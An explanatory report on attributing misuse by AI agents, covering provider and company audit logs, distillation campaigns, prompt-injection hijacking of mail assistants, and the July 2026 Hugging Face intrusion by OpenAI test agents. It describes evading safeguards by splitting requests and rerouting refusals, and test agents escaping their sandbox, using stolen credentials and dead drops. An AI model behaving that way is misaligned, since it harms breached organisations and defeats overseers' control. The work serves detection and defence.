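Operators who hide their location often reveal themselves in what they write. Three Iranian groups reached Claude through virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's network address, and registered with foreign phone numbers. But they told Claude where they worked and what their jobs were, and had it produce documents with their institutions' names in the footer. Similarly, OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that asked ChatGPT to polish internal work reports that revealed how their operation tried to avoid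 exposure.

Other evidence is weaker. OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026) reports that a group of accounts "likely originated in China" and that they used VPNs and wrote in Simplified Chinese, but those two facts alone would fit many honest users. Similarly, *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes users whom OpenAI identified as Russian even though they used VPNs.

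Outside reporting can help connect an operator to a known group. Anthropic found a Russian-speaking operator who used AI to run phishing campaigns against Ukrainian and European officials and to rebuild malware whenever security software detected it. The operator also tampered with hotel Wi-Fi systems to deliver malware to guests' devices, a method Microsoft had described in July 2026 under the name CaptiveCrunch. Anthropic says its findings are consistent with public reports that link the operator to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian espionage group.

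"Consistent with" is appropriately cautious wording, because a match in methods could be an imitation. Balassone and colleagues showed that agents can copy a known group's techniques. In this case Anthropic also had the operator's language, alias and choice of targets. An impostor could fake some of these, but faking them all for months would take more effort.

Even correctly identifying the operator may not reveal who ordered the work. Anthropic used shared hosting to trace about 70 fake news sites to one account, and then traced them to LKM Company, a French advertising agency. It could not determine which clients had paid for the articles. In the Kenyan case, it never identified the operator.

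Sometimes the people working for an influence operation don't know they are part of one. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes a fake research centre in Latin America that Russian operatives appeared to control. OpenAI concluded that the centre's local researchers believed the job was genuine. If one of them had used ChatGPT for the work, the prompts would have looked honest because the researcher wrote them in good faith.

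### Harvesting answers through thousands of accounts

AI developers often train a smaller model on a stronger model's answers, which they call distillation. This is normal when a company uses its own models, but some companies harvest a competitor's answers without permission. Their requests can look like ordinary use. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives a typical prompt, which asks the model to act as an expert data analyst and back its insights with complete reasoning. Anthropic became suspicious because variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

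In February 2026, Anthropic attributed more than 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. The accounts it linked to DeepSeek shared payment methods and sent synchronized requests. Request metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Some evidence came from other companies that had seen the same activity on their own services.

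By September Anthropic had counted a much larger number, 151 million exchanges between May and July that it attributed to Alibaba. The traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. That averaged fewer than 860 per account, which a single busy coding agent could plausibly reach. When Anthropic banned one pool of accounts, the traffic moved to another. Some of the accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi because several companies were using the same middlemen, so an account in one of these pools doesn't identify a single organisation.

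The prompts can be just as misleading. Anthropic found that Moonshot had passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days and shown the customers Claude's answers. The customers thought they were using Moonshot's model, Kimi. One was an engineer at a Chinese state-owned company whose requests contained working passwords. An investigator who judged by the text alone might have wrongly concluded that the engineer was evading Anthropic's ban on use in China.

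OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* reports comparable activity from early July 2026. The operators tried to extract the models' protected reasoning, which OpenAI withholds from the final answer, by manipulating conversations with the models rather than breaking into a database. According to The News International's *ChatGPT under attack?* (2026), OpenAI linked more than 15,000 user accounts to the campaign. Anthropic notes that Google also published a tracker of such attempts earlier in the year.

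Outsiders can check little of this. CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) notes that OpenAI blamed people associated with Moonshot for parts of the campaign without offering hard evidence. Anthropic's claims also rest largely on private logs, and both companies compete with the firms they accuse. The two companies named Moonshot separately, which gives the accusation some support, but they also share information, so their findings may not be fully independent.

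### What the logs leave out

A provider rarely sees what happens after the model has answered. In its 2025 report, Anthropic could not confirm that three of the four operators it featured had ever successfully used what they made. It also loses sight of an influence campaign once the posts go online, so it has to look for them on social media like anyone else. Occasionally an operator reports the outcome to the model. For example, a group in Yemen that was using Claude to write guidance software test-fired a rocket and returned within hours to ask why the test had failed.

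A provider can learn more from an agent's tool results, but these may be false or incomplete. A Malaysian influence platform built with Claude displayed millions of views for one politician's account, and the only evidence for the figure was the operator's own software.

Many requests are equally useful for honest and harmful purposes. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes scammers who used ChatGPT to make their messages sound more like a native speaker's. Many job applicants want the same help. The problem is acute in security work, because a company that wants to test its defences needs someone to attack them.

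Context often shows whether an operator is misusing a model, but the operator can keep that context out of the conversations. A Chinese studio used Claude to play more than 4,700 characters on dating apps that it advertised as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, the characters talked to at least 25,000 people. The instructions given to Claude resembled those of an ordinary role-play or companion service. The deception lay in the advertising and the paid message quotas, which didn't appear in the conversations.

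Dividing up the work also hides context. An Iranian developer of surveillance malware used free accounts spread over 16 organisations, each with a single user. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but its safeguards were less consistent when the developer asked for the same software in small pieces. Providers can look for connections between such accounts, but this is much harder when the pieces go to different companies, as in the dating scheme, where other developers' models handled the pictures and suggested replies for paid human workers.

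OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) noted that operators increasingly appeared to use several models. One Russian campaign used ChatGPT to write prompts that seemed intended for other companies' video generators. OpenAI would have a record of the prompts but not of the videos. The 2026 report of the same title adds that operators seldom keep to one platform, so a provider that shares its findings with other companies may help them trace the rest of an operation.

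Resellers stand between the provider and the user. Some are legitimate cloud companies that offer a developer's models to their own customers and may hold the billing details that would identify a user. Others are fraudulent. Anthropic found one network that managed more than 20,000 accounts at once, mixed harvesting with unrelated customers' requests, and replaced accounts as Anthropic banned them. Such networks also spread their traffic across cloud platforms. In another case, one account belonging to a reseller served more than a dozen unrelated customers. Anthropic could see that one of them had used it to draft a grant application for research on poxviruses, but the account's registration details were the reseller's.

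Investigators can reconstruct less of what happened when a provider keeps text only briefly or not at all. One platform served dozens of life-science researchers in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. It routed their requests through American servers and a zero-retention service that hid the content. Anthropic discovered the platform because a safety classifier blocked a request to help with a grant application on making the chikungunya virus more transmissible. Real-time checks can still work when nobody keeps the text, but if they miss something, investigators have little to review later.

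A provider has no log of what people do with an open-weight model they run locally. A consultant in Mali used Claude to design a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards, and the finished system ran on local models. Anthropic banned the consultant's account, which stopped the design work but did not affect the system already in use.

### Verifying users, and where the others go

Providers have responded by asking some users to verify their identity. Anthropic can require an identity check when it sees signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail. Its most capable models block plainly prohibited requests, such as ransomware development, in real time. Through its Cyber Verification Program, security professionals can continue to do risky work that defenders also need to do.

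Verifying users gives a provider information that the text of a request can't. A classifier may be unable to distinguish a penetration tester from an intruder, but a verified identity and an employer can help. Verification also separates users into groups with different base rates of misuse, so a request for attack tools deserves more suspicion if it comes from a user who declined verification.

Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about biology after finding researchers who used Claude to redesign toxins. Their stated aims were mostly medical, but the same methods could produce new painkillers or new poisons. Anthropic's classifier let most of the work through because the company had designed it to stop novices from making known biological weapons. The company now argues that it can safely offer its strongest biology capabilities only to trusted users, and only if it retains enough data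 to detect misuse. Retaining data reduces privacy for honest customers, and smaller laboratories may find it harder to prove their credentials.

Verification is only as reliable as the link between the verified person and whoever is using the account. Someone who steals a security firm's key might also gain the firm's permissions. Fraudsters have also learned to defeat identity checks. One group that Anthropic investigated sent victims to a fake verification site, which relayed their details to the real one. The victims completed a genuine check, and the group took over the verified session.

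Anthropic tries both to catch accounts that harvest Claude's answers and to make those answers less useful to them. Claude summarises its reasoning instead of showing it in full, and on newer models, recently created API accounts cannot edit earlier parts of a conversation to extract the full reasoning. Anthropic also prefers to attribute a group of accounts to an organisation before acting, so that it can ban all of them together.

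Stronger safeguards on one model can push operators towards another. Anthropic reports that Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, gave up trying to harvest cybersecurity skills from Anthropic's Fable model because the safeguards spoiled the results. Zhipu's staff switched to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model, whose safeguards they judged to be weaker. When Claude was likely to refuse a request, the chikungunya researchers' platform automatically sent it to a competitor's model. Anthropic banned the platform's accounts in May 2026, but the operator regained access within days.

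## What organisations can tell about agents inside their systems

A company whose own staff run agents has information that the platform and the model provider lack. It knows which employee holds an account, what her job is, and often which programs were running on her laptop, and it can ask her what she was doing. But an investigation usually starts from the audit log, the company's record of who did what, where an agent's actions may appear under several different names.

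### Whose name appears in the audit log

Many companies first use agents as coding assistants, such as Copilot from the code-hosting company GitHub, which can run in GitHub's cloud or on a developer's own machine. When the cloud version changes code, the change lists Copilot as author and the developer who assigned the task as co-author. It also links to the session log, according to GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026). In GitHub's audit log, entries for agent actions mark the actor as an agent, name the person who started it and, if the action came from an agent session, include the session's identifier, according to GitHub's *Audit log events for agents*.

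The audit log covers agents on GitHub's website but not the prompts that developers send to Copilot from their own machines. GitHub notes that some companies have built their own tools to collect events from local sessions. In July, GitHub's *Copilot agent session streaming is now in public preview* (2026) announced an alternative that sends prompts, responses and tool calls from every version of Copilot to the company's own logging system. Only some enterprise customers can use it, and they have to turn it on. Without such records, a local agent that uses the developer's credentials can look exactly like the developer.

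The audit log for Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's office software, records the user and, where an agent was involved, the agent's ID, name and version. It also records which files and emails the assistant opened, and whether it read or changed them. The log includes an ID for each prompt and response but not the text, which is kept in the user's mailbox. Investigators can search for it there with the tool they use to gather evidence for legal cases.

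An agent can also run under a service account, which belongs to a piece of software rather than a person. The software holds a key that may stay valid for months or years, and the log records only the service account. If ten employees send requests through the same agent, all their requests appear under that account. Teleport, which sells access-control software, describes this problem in agents built with Amazon's AgentCore. By default, a tool can identify AgentCore as the caller but not the person who made the request.

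Connectors link a model to a company's data and services. Amazon Web Services (AWS) runs several that let an agent use an employee's existing credentials, including one that can call more than 15,000 cloud functions. AWS marks each request that comes through these connectors, so a company can separate them from the employee's direct requests. AWS says the log entry for a tool call also contains an exact copy of the agent's request and a session identifier. But the marker shows only that a request came through a connector, so requests an agent makes with the same credentials through AWS's ordinary command-line program are unmarked.

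| How the agent acts | Name in the log | Can the log separate person and agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot in GitHub's cloud | Copilot, and the person who started it | Yes |
| Coding agent on a developer's machine | Usually the developer | Often not, without extra logging |
| Microsoft's office assistant | The user, plus an agent ID where there is one | Yes, but the prompts are stored elsewhere |
| Service account with a shared key | The service account | No, the person is missing unless the software passes the name on |
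| Connector run by AWS | The employee whose credentials it uses | Yes, unless the agent bypasses the connector |

### One email in three logs

Even when the logs contain enough information to show what an agent did, an investigator may have to piece it together. Graeber tested this in *Investigating suspicious AI workflows in Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, using Microsoft's system for giving agents their own identities. In May 2026, Graeber had an agent send an email with the subject "Here is your invoice" to an outside address, then tried to reconstruct what had happened.

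The mail log listed Graeber as the user and had the agent's ID in a separate field. Its network address belonged to Microsoft. The real address was in a second log, which records requests to Microsoft's programming interface. The sign-in log contained the agent's name, "Agent001", and its permissions. Graeber could connect the three logs because they shared identifiers.

Graeber had to infer that the agent was acting for a person, because no log recorded this directly. In the sign-in log, one field marked the program as an agent and another marked the account it acted for as not an agent. An analyst who didn't know what that combination meant could easily have missed it. The mail log also shows that the request turned off saving to the sent-items folder, so the account holder might never have noticed the email.

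A Microsoft FAQ available in May 2026 said that audit logs did not distinguish agents from other identities by default and told investigators to look up each ID, but a later Microsoft page describes a field that marks agents directly. One of Graeber's audit entries from 8 May already has the field, so the FAQ was probably out of date. Microsoft's *Extend Sign-In Log Monitoring to Cover Agent Identity Traffic* warns that existing alerts and monitoring rules don't recognise the new values, so many companies may still not benefit from the field.

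### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its legitimate authority on their behalf. In the classic example, a compiler (a program that translates code) had permission to write to a folder that also held a billing file. A customer without that permission told the compiler to save its output under the billing file's name, and the compiler overwrote the file.

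A hijacked agent is a confused deputy, a program tricked into misusing its legitimate permissions. When an assistant tries to open a mailbox, the mail service confirms that it has permission but does not check whether the instruction came from the employee or from an email the assistant has just read. Graeber explains that Microsoft limits an agent acting for a person to actions that both the agent's permissions and the person's role allow. This reduces the damage, but if the employee and her assistant are both allowed to send invoices to outsiders, a hijacker can use the assistant to send them.

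In the invented mailbox case, this makes the employee look guilty. Companies use insider-risk software to look for staff who steal data, and Microsoft lets them put agents under the same policies as users. Such software might well raise an alarm when 4,000 messages go to an outside drive. The employee is allowed to read the messages, and the alarm would point to her account, her own laptop and a valid token, much as it would if she had stolen the data herself.

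The best evidence in her favour would be her prompt, the hostile email and the tool calls that followed it. The audit log for Microsoft's assistant lists the emails the assistant opened, which would help investigators find the hostile one. The log also flags attempts to get round the assistant's safeguards, but Microsoft defines the flag as applying to the prompt, so instructions hidden in an email might not trigger it.

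Investigators could also mistake an employee's deliberate theft for a hijacking. A dishonest employee could use an outside account to send herself an email with hidden instructions, ask her assistant to summarise her inbox, and blame the theft on a hijacking. The prompt and tool calls would look the same as in a real attack. To tell the difference, investigators would need to find out who sent the email and who controls the drive.

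An employee's approval of an agent's action does not establish what she intended, because a log may record that she clicked "approve" but not whether she read what she was approving. A software engineer interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* expected harm from people who give agents too much freedom and review their work less carefully over time. The engineer linked this habit to recent cloud outages.

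### Attackers who hide among a company's AI tools

Staff at many companies use AI services all day, so traffic to those services attracts little attention. Microsoft's *SesameOp novel backdoor uses OpenAI Assistants API for command and control* (2025) describes malware that exploited this by fetching commands from an OpenAI account and sending the results back to it.

Microsoft's investigators found SesameOp in July 2025, in a network where the intruders had been present for several months. They had already discovered that the intruders had tampered with some programming tools, so they searched for similar tools that were loading unusual files. One of those files was SesameOp, so they found it through this search rather than through its traffic to OpenAI.

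OpenAI then identified and disabled an API key and an account that the intruders were believed to have used. The account had made only a few kinds of API call and had never run a model. The commands and results were encrypted, so a classifier for harmful prompts would have had no readable text to check. OpenAI needed evidence from the victim to find the account, which the investigators could not shut down themselves. Microsoft concluded that the purpose was espionage but did not name the group responsible.

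Microsoft also published a search that lists which programs connect to OpenAI's API, on how many devices and on how many days. In a company where many people use AI, a connection to OpenAI is weak evidence of misuse, but it is stronger evidence if it comes from a program with no obvious reason to use AI.

Akamai has since reported another piece of malware that hid its traffic among requests to AI models. As in the earlier case, people found the malware by looking for it. Akamai's threat hunters were searching customers' networks for intruders that had set off no alarm.

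*An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* (Cruz, Bareil et al., 2026) describes a 2026 ransomware case investigated by Unit 42, part of the security company Palo Alto Networks. The attacker's agents got in through a public interface, found passwords in the victim's code and obtained keys to its cloud in less than ten hours. Unit 42 estimates that human attackers would have needed about two weeks. The attacker then used the keys to run further work on the victim's own AI models, so the traffic was hidden among the victim's and the victim had to pay for it.

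Investigators found files of structured notes the agents had used to share information, and scripts that appeared to be written by AI. The attacker also had an agent write an 80-page report on the company's security weaknesses, and talked about the method during ransom negotiations. Cruz and colleagues do not explain how the company first noticed the attack. They advise defenders to look for bursts of requests, sign-ins to many systems at once, and AI use by accounts that don't normally use it.

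The case only partly illustrates permitted actions, because the agents had to break in first. Once they had the keys, how much the company could see of what they were doing depended on its log settings. According to SenseOn, a security company, Amazon's and Google's services for running models in a customer's own cloud do not record prompts and responses by default. A company that keeps the default on Amazon's service can usually tell which account called a model and when, but not what the caller asked for.

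ITPro's *AI agents could make living off the land attacks ‘much more dangerous’* reports that the security company CrowdStrike has seen attackers exploit legitimate AI tools at dozens of organisations, making assistants generate malicious commands and steal data. CrowdStrike sells protection against such attacks, and its count doesn't show how common they are without the number of organisations it was monitoring.

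### Agents the company doesn't know about

This assumes the company knows which agents it has. ITPro also cites a survey in which 68 per cent of respondents said they could not accurately tell agents' activity from people's, but the survey measured their confidence rather than their performance. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) instead tested several detectors on company computers, using 12 agents and 9 harmless workloads.

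A detector that recognised known products missed every agent that wasn't part of a known product. Rules based on a program's structure, such as its connections and the programs it started, missed an agent that ran on a local model and one that controlled a browser instead of a command shell. The rules also couldn't distinguish agents from harmless programs that behaved the same way but contacted a different kind of remote service.

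The researchers' tool, Agent Detector, could separate the twins because it identified the remote service, but it missed an agent that reached its model through an undisclosed relay. The researchers acknowledge that the test favoured their tool. They had used some of the test cases to correct its earlier errors, and they scanned each agent in the first seconds after it started, when detection was easiest. Two of its detections worked in only three of five runs. With so few cases, the test is more useful for showing where each approach fails than for ranking the approaches.

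An unapproved agent may be harmless. For example, an employee may have installed it only to get help with a spreadsheet. Once the company finds the agent, it can ask the employee about it and start recording what the agent does.

### Separate identities, narrow credentials and better logs

Giving each agent its own identity helps investigators work out which program acted, but it is less useful for stopping an agent that acts for a person. According to EntraDiff, which tracks changes to Microsoft's documentation, access policies aimed at an agent's identity don't cover requests it makes on a user's behalf. Microsoft checks the user's identity instead. A company's strict policy for its mail assistant might therefore not apply when the assistant handles an employee's mail on their behalf.

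Short-lived credentials mainly help against theft. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates used one stolen AI key for about three weeks. They couldn't have done that if the key had expired after an hour and they had no way to renew it. Expiry does little against hijacking, because the hijacked agent's own software keeps getting new tokens.

Narrow permissions help against both. Graeber's agent could read, change and send mail, but an assistant that only summarises mail has no need to change or send it. In the ransomware case, the attacker tried to plant backdoors in files that set up the company's cloud systems. Unit 42 reports that a rule protecting those files from unreviewed changes stopped the attempt, even though the attacker already had administrators' credentials.

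The restriction has to cover every route the agent can take. With the AWS marker, a company can let agents read stored files through a connector but not delete them. But if an employee's own credentials still allow deletion, a coding agent on her laptop could use them to delete the files through the command line. Giving the agent a separate credential that never allows deletion would be safer, but only if the agent can't access hers.

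Blocking an agent also needs care. Microsoft warns that an agent does not detect when a data-protection rule has blocked its action, so the agent's owner has to watch for effects on later steps. Each permission a company removes also makes an assistant safer but less useful, since people often want one for its ability to work across their mail, files and calendar.

Logs of prompts and tool calls are the best evidence of intention that a company can collect, but it has to arrange for them in advance. GitHub keeps audit events for 180 days, but customers in its session-log preview can download only the last 48 hours of prompts and responses on demand. Unless they have already set up streaming, investigators who start a week later may have a record of the action but not the prompt. Full logs are also a security risk because they can contain passwords and confidential documents that an intruder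 would want.

### Whether agents are easier to baseline than people

Baselines depend on regular behaviour, and some agents behave very regularly. A company might build an agent that reads an invoice, checks it against an order and files it. If that agent starts searching the personnel records, something is probably wrong, although a person in the accounts department might have good reasons to do the same.

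*TraceAegis* (2025) proposes building such a profile from an agent's tool calls alone. The method records each tool's inputs and outputs and the order of the calls, all of which a company can collect at the gateway the calls pass through. It doesn't need the agent's prompts or reasoning, which a company may be unable to get if it bought the agent. A machine-learning engineer interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* suggested a simpler sign for coding agents, which is that an agent saves less and less work but runs code continuously. This change should be visible in the company's internal logs.

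Companies can also experiment on an agent in ways they can't on an employee. They can give it the same task a hundred times and record how much its behaviour varies. If they suspect that an email hijacked the agent, they can show the same email to a copy of the agent in a closed test environment and see what the copy does. A model's answers vary, so one harmless run wouldn't show that the email was safe, but repeated hijackings would be strong evidence that it caused the original one.

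Agents lack many of the signals that companies use to judge people. Microsoft notes that an agent can get access without the device, location and extra sign-in checks that accompany a person's session. An employee's account looks suspicious if it signs in from two continents within an hour, but a cloud agent may have no usual location. Graeber expects that establishing a baseline of normal behaviour will be very different for agents than for people.

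Setting a baseline is even harder for general assistants, because their work changes with every request. A baseline broad enough to cover all of that work will also cover a good deal of misuse, while a narrower one will raise false alarms whenever the employee asks for something new.

Model updates can change the behaviour of many agents at once. Suppose a company has 500 agents, and its software wrongly flags five of them, or 1 per cent, on a normal day. If an update changes the behaviour of a third of the agents enough to set off alarms, the company will get about 170 alarms that day and could easily overlook a hijacked agent among them. Comparing agents with one another won't necessarily help. As *Signals in the Noise* points out, a fault in an agent that many companies share spreads to all the vendor's customers, so a harmful change could look like an ordinary update.

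The company could let the baseline adapt, but the misuse may then become part of what counts as normal. *From Noise to Signal* (2026) notes that statistical baselines catch sudden changes well but can lose sensitivity when odd behaviour continues. An attacker who has an agent copy a few more files each week might never cause a sudden change. Testing a new model on familiar tasks before it goes live would be safer, because the company could then update the baseline from sessions it controls.

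Microsoft already sells software that keeps a baseline for each agent. It flags an agent that uses unfamiliar resources, signs in unusually often, tries to reach something it isn't allowed to, or acts for a user whose account already looks compromised. Microsoft gives no error rates, and it computes all these warnings offline rather than as the agent acts. A warning could come too late in an attack like the one Unit 42 investigated, which took less than ten hours.

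The hijacked assistant in the mailbox case might not trigger any of them. It reads a mailbox it reads every day, using a token it already has, for an employee whose account is in good standing. If it has saved attachments to cloud drives before, even the upload may seem familiar. A baseline that included the number of messages and the owner of the drive would be more likely to detect the hijacking.

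Agents are therefore most likely to be easier to baseline when they have one narrow job. Companies have some control over this, since they decide how to divide up the work. If one agent reads mail, another files invoices and a third uploads documents, each would have a clearer routine than a single assistant that does everything. But an attacker could then spread the steps of an attack across all three agents, and the company would have to connect their logs to see it.

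## What attribution has to establish, and the Hugging Face case

A company can learn which actions belong together by connecting the logs of several agents, but it may still not know whose agents they were or whether anyone intended the harm they did. Attribution has to establish both, usually in several steps, each with its own evidence.

### From an action to an intention

In the invented mailbox case, a session copied 4,000 messages to an outside drive. An investigator who starts from those copies has five steps to take:

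1. From the action to an agent. The investigator works out which actions have the same source and whether that source is an agent. One token and one session identifier connect the search for invoices to the 4,000 reads. The pace suggests software, though a simple script could read mail just as fast.
2. From the agent to a model and its provider. An agent may give its model's name, or its writing may resemble a known model's. If it ran on the firm's laptop, the firm's network logs may show calls to a provider. An open-weight model may have no provider to ask.
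3. From the model to a session and an account. The provider searches its logs for the session that produced the actions, perhaps by time or by an unusual phrase, and finds the customer account it belongs to.
4. From the account to a person or organisation. Payment details, identity checks and sign-in addresses help here. If a thief used a stolen API key, they lead to the victim of the theft.
5. From the person to an intention. The agent's instructions are usually the best evidence, but a thief can word them as the owner would, so the investigator also needs to know whose drive it is.

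If an investigator is 90 per cent sure of each of the five steps and the errors are independent, the whole chain has only a 59 per cent chance of being right. But one piece of evidence can settle several steps at once. A provider that finds the stolen invoices in a customer's session has identified the model, the session and the account. Investigators can also skip steps, because a server's name can point to a company before anyone knows which model the company was running.

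### What agents add to an older problem

Attribution involved several levels of analysis even when all intruders were human. In *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (2015), Thomas Rid and Ben Buchanan, then at King's College London, argue that attribution is a gradual reduction of uncertainty on three levels, rather than a puzzle that investigators either solve or fail to solve. On the tactical level, investigators ask how the attack worked technically. On the operational level, they combine the technical findings with other information to work out what kind of operation it was and what kind of attacker could have run it. On the strategic level, they ask who was responsible for the attack, what the motive was and how much the attack matters.

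Investigators use findings on one level to guide the search on the others. How far they get depends on their skill, their time and how badly the victim wants an answer, so a government may identify the source of a serious attack but never try to trace a minor one. Rid and Buchanan also treat public communication as part of attribution, since an accusation has to persuade people who can't see all the evidence.

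Most of this also applies to agents. The tactical and operational levels cover roughly the first step, and the strategic level covers the last two. The steps in between, to a model and then to a session and account, have no close counterpart, because the company hosting a model may have a transcript of the agent's decisions, which no outside company had for a human intruder.

A human group that attacks has a motive, even if investigators never discover it. When an agent attacks, however, investigators can trace every action to the right organisation and find that nobody there wanted the attack. A setting may have been wrong, or the model may have gone beyond its task. If somebody hijacked the agent, that person intended the harm but has no connection to the account.

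Establishing that nobody intended the harm is harder than finding a motive. The investigator needs the agent's instructions, its set-up and some record of why it acted as it did, and most of this belongs to the operator. An operator who intended the harm has an obvious reason to blame the model.

### Nine days in July

The intrusion into Hugging Face in July 2026 is a good test of these steps because both the victim and the operator have published detailed accounts. OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether an agent can find and exploit software flaws. The agents were not supposed to have direct internet access, but they got out by exploiting flaws in the software around them. They then broke into Hugging Face, which they had inferred might hold material related to the test.

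| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July | Agents in the test reach the internet |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents compromise Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion by an agent system, model unknown |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intrusion affected its data |
| 19 July | An internal alert leads OpenAI to its ExploitGym tests |
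| 20 July | The two companies compare evidence and find a match |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

These dates come mainly from OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates OpenAI's customer inquiry to 16 July. The correct date is probably 17 July, because that timeline follows a short conference talk and the written report is more specific.

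The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The match came nine days after the first compromise.

### Thousands of actions, hundreds of agents

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with a system that uses language models to sort through security signals. Accounts differ on the date. The company's disclosure, published on a Thursday, dated the detection to "earlier this week", which would mean Monday 13 July at the earliest. According to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Tom's Hardware, Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, which points to Saturday 11 July. Hugging Face later changed its alerting so that a serious signal would reach staff within minutes on any day of the week, so the weekend may have delayed its response.

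The best evidence came from a machine that neither company owned. A customer of Modal, a cloud company, had an application that was open to anyone on the internet, and the agents used it as a base. Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from there while it was fighting the intrusion. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face as finding about 17,600 actions in some 6,280 clusters, between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 on 13 July. The replay that accompanies Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) gives the exact total as 17,613.

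Staff matched these actions with the company's own server logs. The agents had encrypted much of what they sent. After hosted models refused much of the forensic work, staff deciphered most of the encrypted material with an open-weight model. Most of the recorded actions failed. The total covers only what Hugging Face could recover, so nobody outside OpenAI knows how many actions the agents took.

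This was strong evidence for the first step. The number and speed of the actions pointed to an agent system, and Hugging Face guessed, almost correctly, that somebody had built it on software for security research. But the company's later timeline describes the work of one agent, when there were hundreds. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that roughly 1,200 agents had used an improvised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

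To the victim, hundreds of agents that share a base and a set of stolen credentials look like a single agent. Mistaking them for one agent did little harm in this case, since they all belonged to OpenAI. If agents from two operators had shared the same base, an investigator who assumed a single source could have blamed one operator for what both operators' agents did.

Hugging Face could not take the second step, which was to identify the model. Comparing the agents' writing with samples from known models, as Pasquini and colleagues did with their decoys, might have identified GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released that month. But an internal prototype had carried out most of the activity, and no outsider would have had samples of its writing.

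Even OpenAI's account of the models changed. On 21 July it said they were GPT-5.6 Sol and an unnamed "pre-release" model. A week later it said the second was a research prototype it had never meant to release. Its president, Greg Brockman, had meanwhile described the two as the ones OpenAI had mentioned from "a combination of different models", according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). The August report put the number of models at two.

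### Accounts that belonged to strangers

An investigator who followed the accounts would have reached innocent people. On 10 July, one agent found the access tokens of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and shared them on the message board. Anything the agents did with those tokens appeared under those users' names.

The agents also used other people's accounts on services besides Hugging Face. They found credentials for a customer's account at a storage service, which OpenAI's report calls Organization 1, in an archive of leaked text, and used the account to store stolen data and attack files. OpenAI counted four such accounts across the incident, each on a different service. The agents used one as a relay and one for storage, and only read from the other two.

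Modal's case shows how easily the wrong party can be blamed. The attack reached Hugging Face's servers from Modal's machines, and once reporters learned that the agents had been on Modal's systems, Modal looked like a second hacked company. Hugging Face then revised its account to clarify that the agents had got into a customer's unprotected application and had not compromised Modal's own infrastructure.

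Some of the evidence was public, because the agents passed commands and results through public datasets on Hugging Face's own site. The security company HiddenLayer (2026) says that during the incident its monitoring picked up two public repositories that the agents used as dead drops (places to leave data for someone else to collect). It published its analysis on 31 July, ten days after OpenAI came forward.

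### How the two companies matched their evidence

An alert about a different attack led OpenAI to the answer. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged unusual requests connected with an internal server that supplied software packages to research agents. Agents in later test runs were breaking into OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI says this activity played no part in the Hugging Face intrusion and that nothing at the time suggested a link.

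Investigators traced the alert to ExploitGym. They also found that an earlier run of the test had used a file in the Organization 1 account. The files they preserved from that account included credentials for Hugging Face. On 20 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face so that it could revoke them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while responding to an intrusion into its own systems, and that its evidence contained the name of OpenAI's package server and the same Organization 1 account.

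The two credentials alone were moderate evidence of a common incident. OpenAI's report doesn't say whether they were user tokens that had leaked in public, which a second thief could also have found, or secrets that the agents took from inside Hugging Face. The report claims only that the overlap made a common incident possible. The storage account has a similar weakness as evidence, because its credentials had leaked. Still, it is very unlikely that two unrelated intruders picked the same leaked account in the same week and used it against the same company.

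The server name pointed directly to OpenAI and is hard to explain unless the attack had passed through OpenAI's research systems. But an outsider who had broken into OpenAI and attacked from there would have left the same name. Only OpenAI's records of its agents' sessions could rule that out, so the second and third steps depended on the company whose agents had carried out the attack.

The two companies found the match between their logs because OpenAI asked for a routine precaution and mentioned specific credentials. No planted signal or shared identifier connected the logs. If the agents had left OpenAI's own systems alone on 19 July, the request might have come much later or not at all.

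OpenAI had also contacted Hugging Face three days earlier, on 17 July, but it asked as a possible victim, and there is no sign that anyone compared evidence. Reuters, as relayed by Security Affairs, dates the companies' first conversation about the breach to around 20 July. In hindsight, OpenAI had reason to ask more, because Hugging Face had described a swarm of short-lived sandboxes running what looked like security-research software, and OpenAI was running tests of roughly that kind.

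### When Hugging Face held the clue

Hugging Face had the name of OpenAI's server by 20 July, the day it told OpenAI so. The published sources give no earlier date, but they narrow the range of possible dates.

The recovered actions end on 13 July, and Hugging Face got the logs from the agents' base while it was stopping the agents. Its 16 July disclosure already mentions an analysis of more than 17,000 events, nearly the final total. So the company probably had the name in some form by 16 July, whether it was in those logs or in Hugging Face's own server logs.

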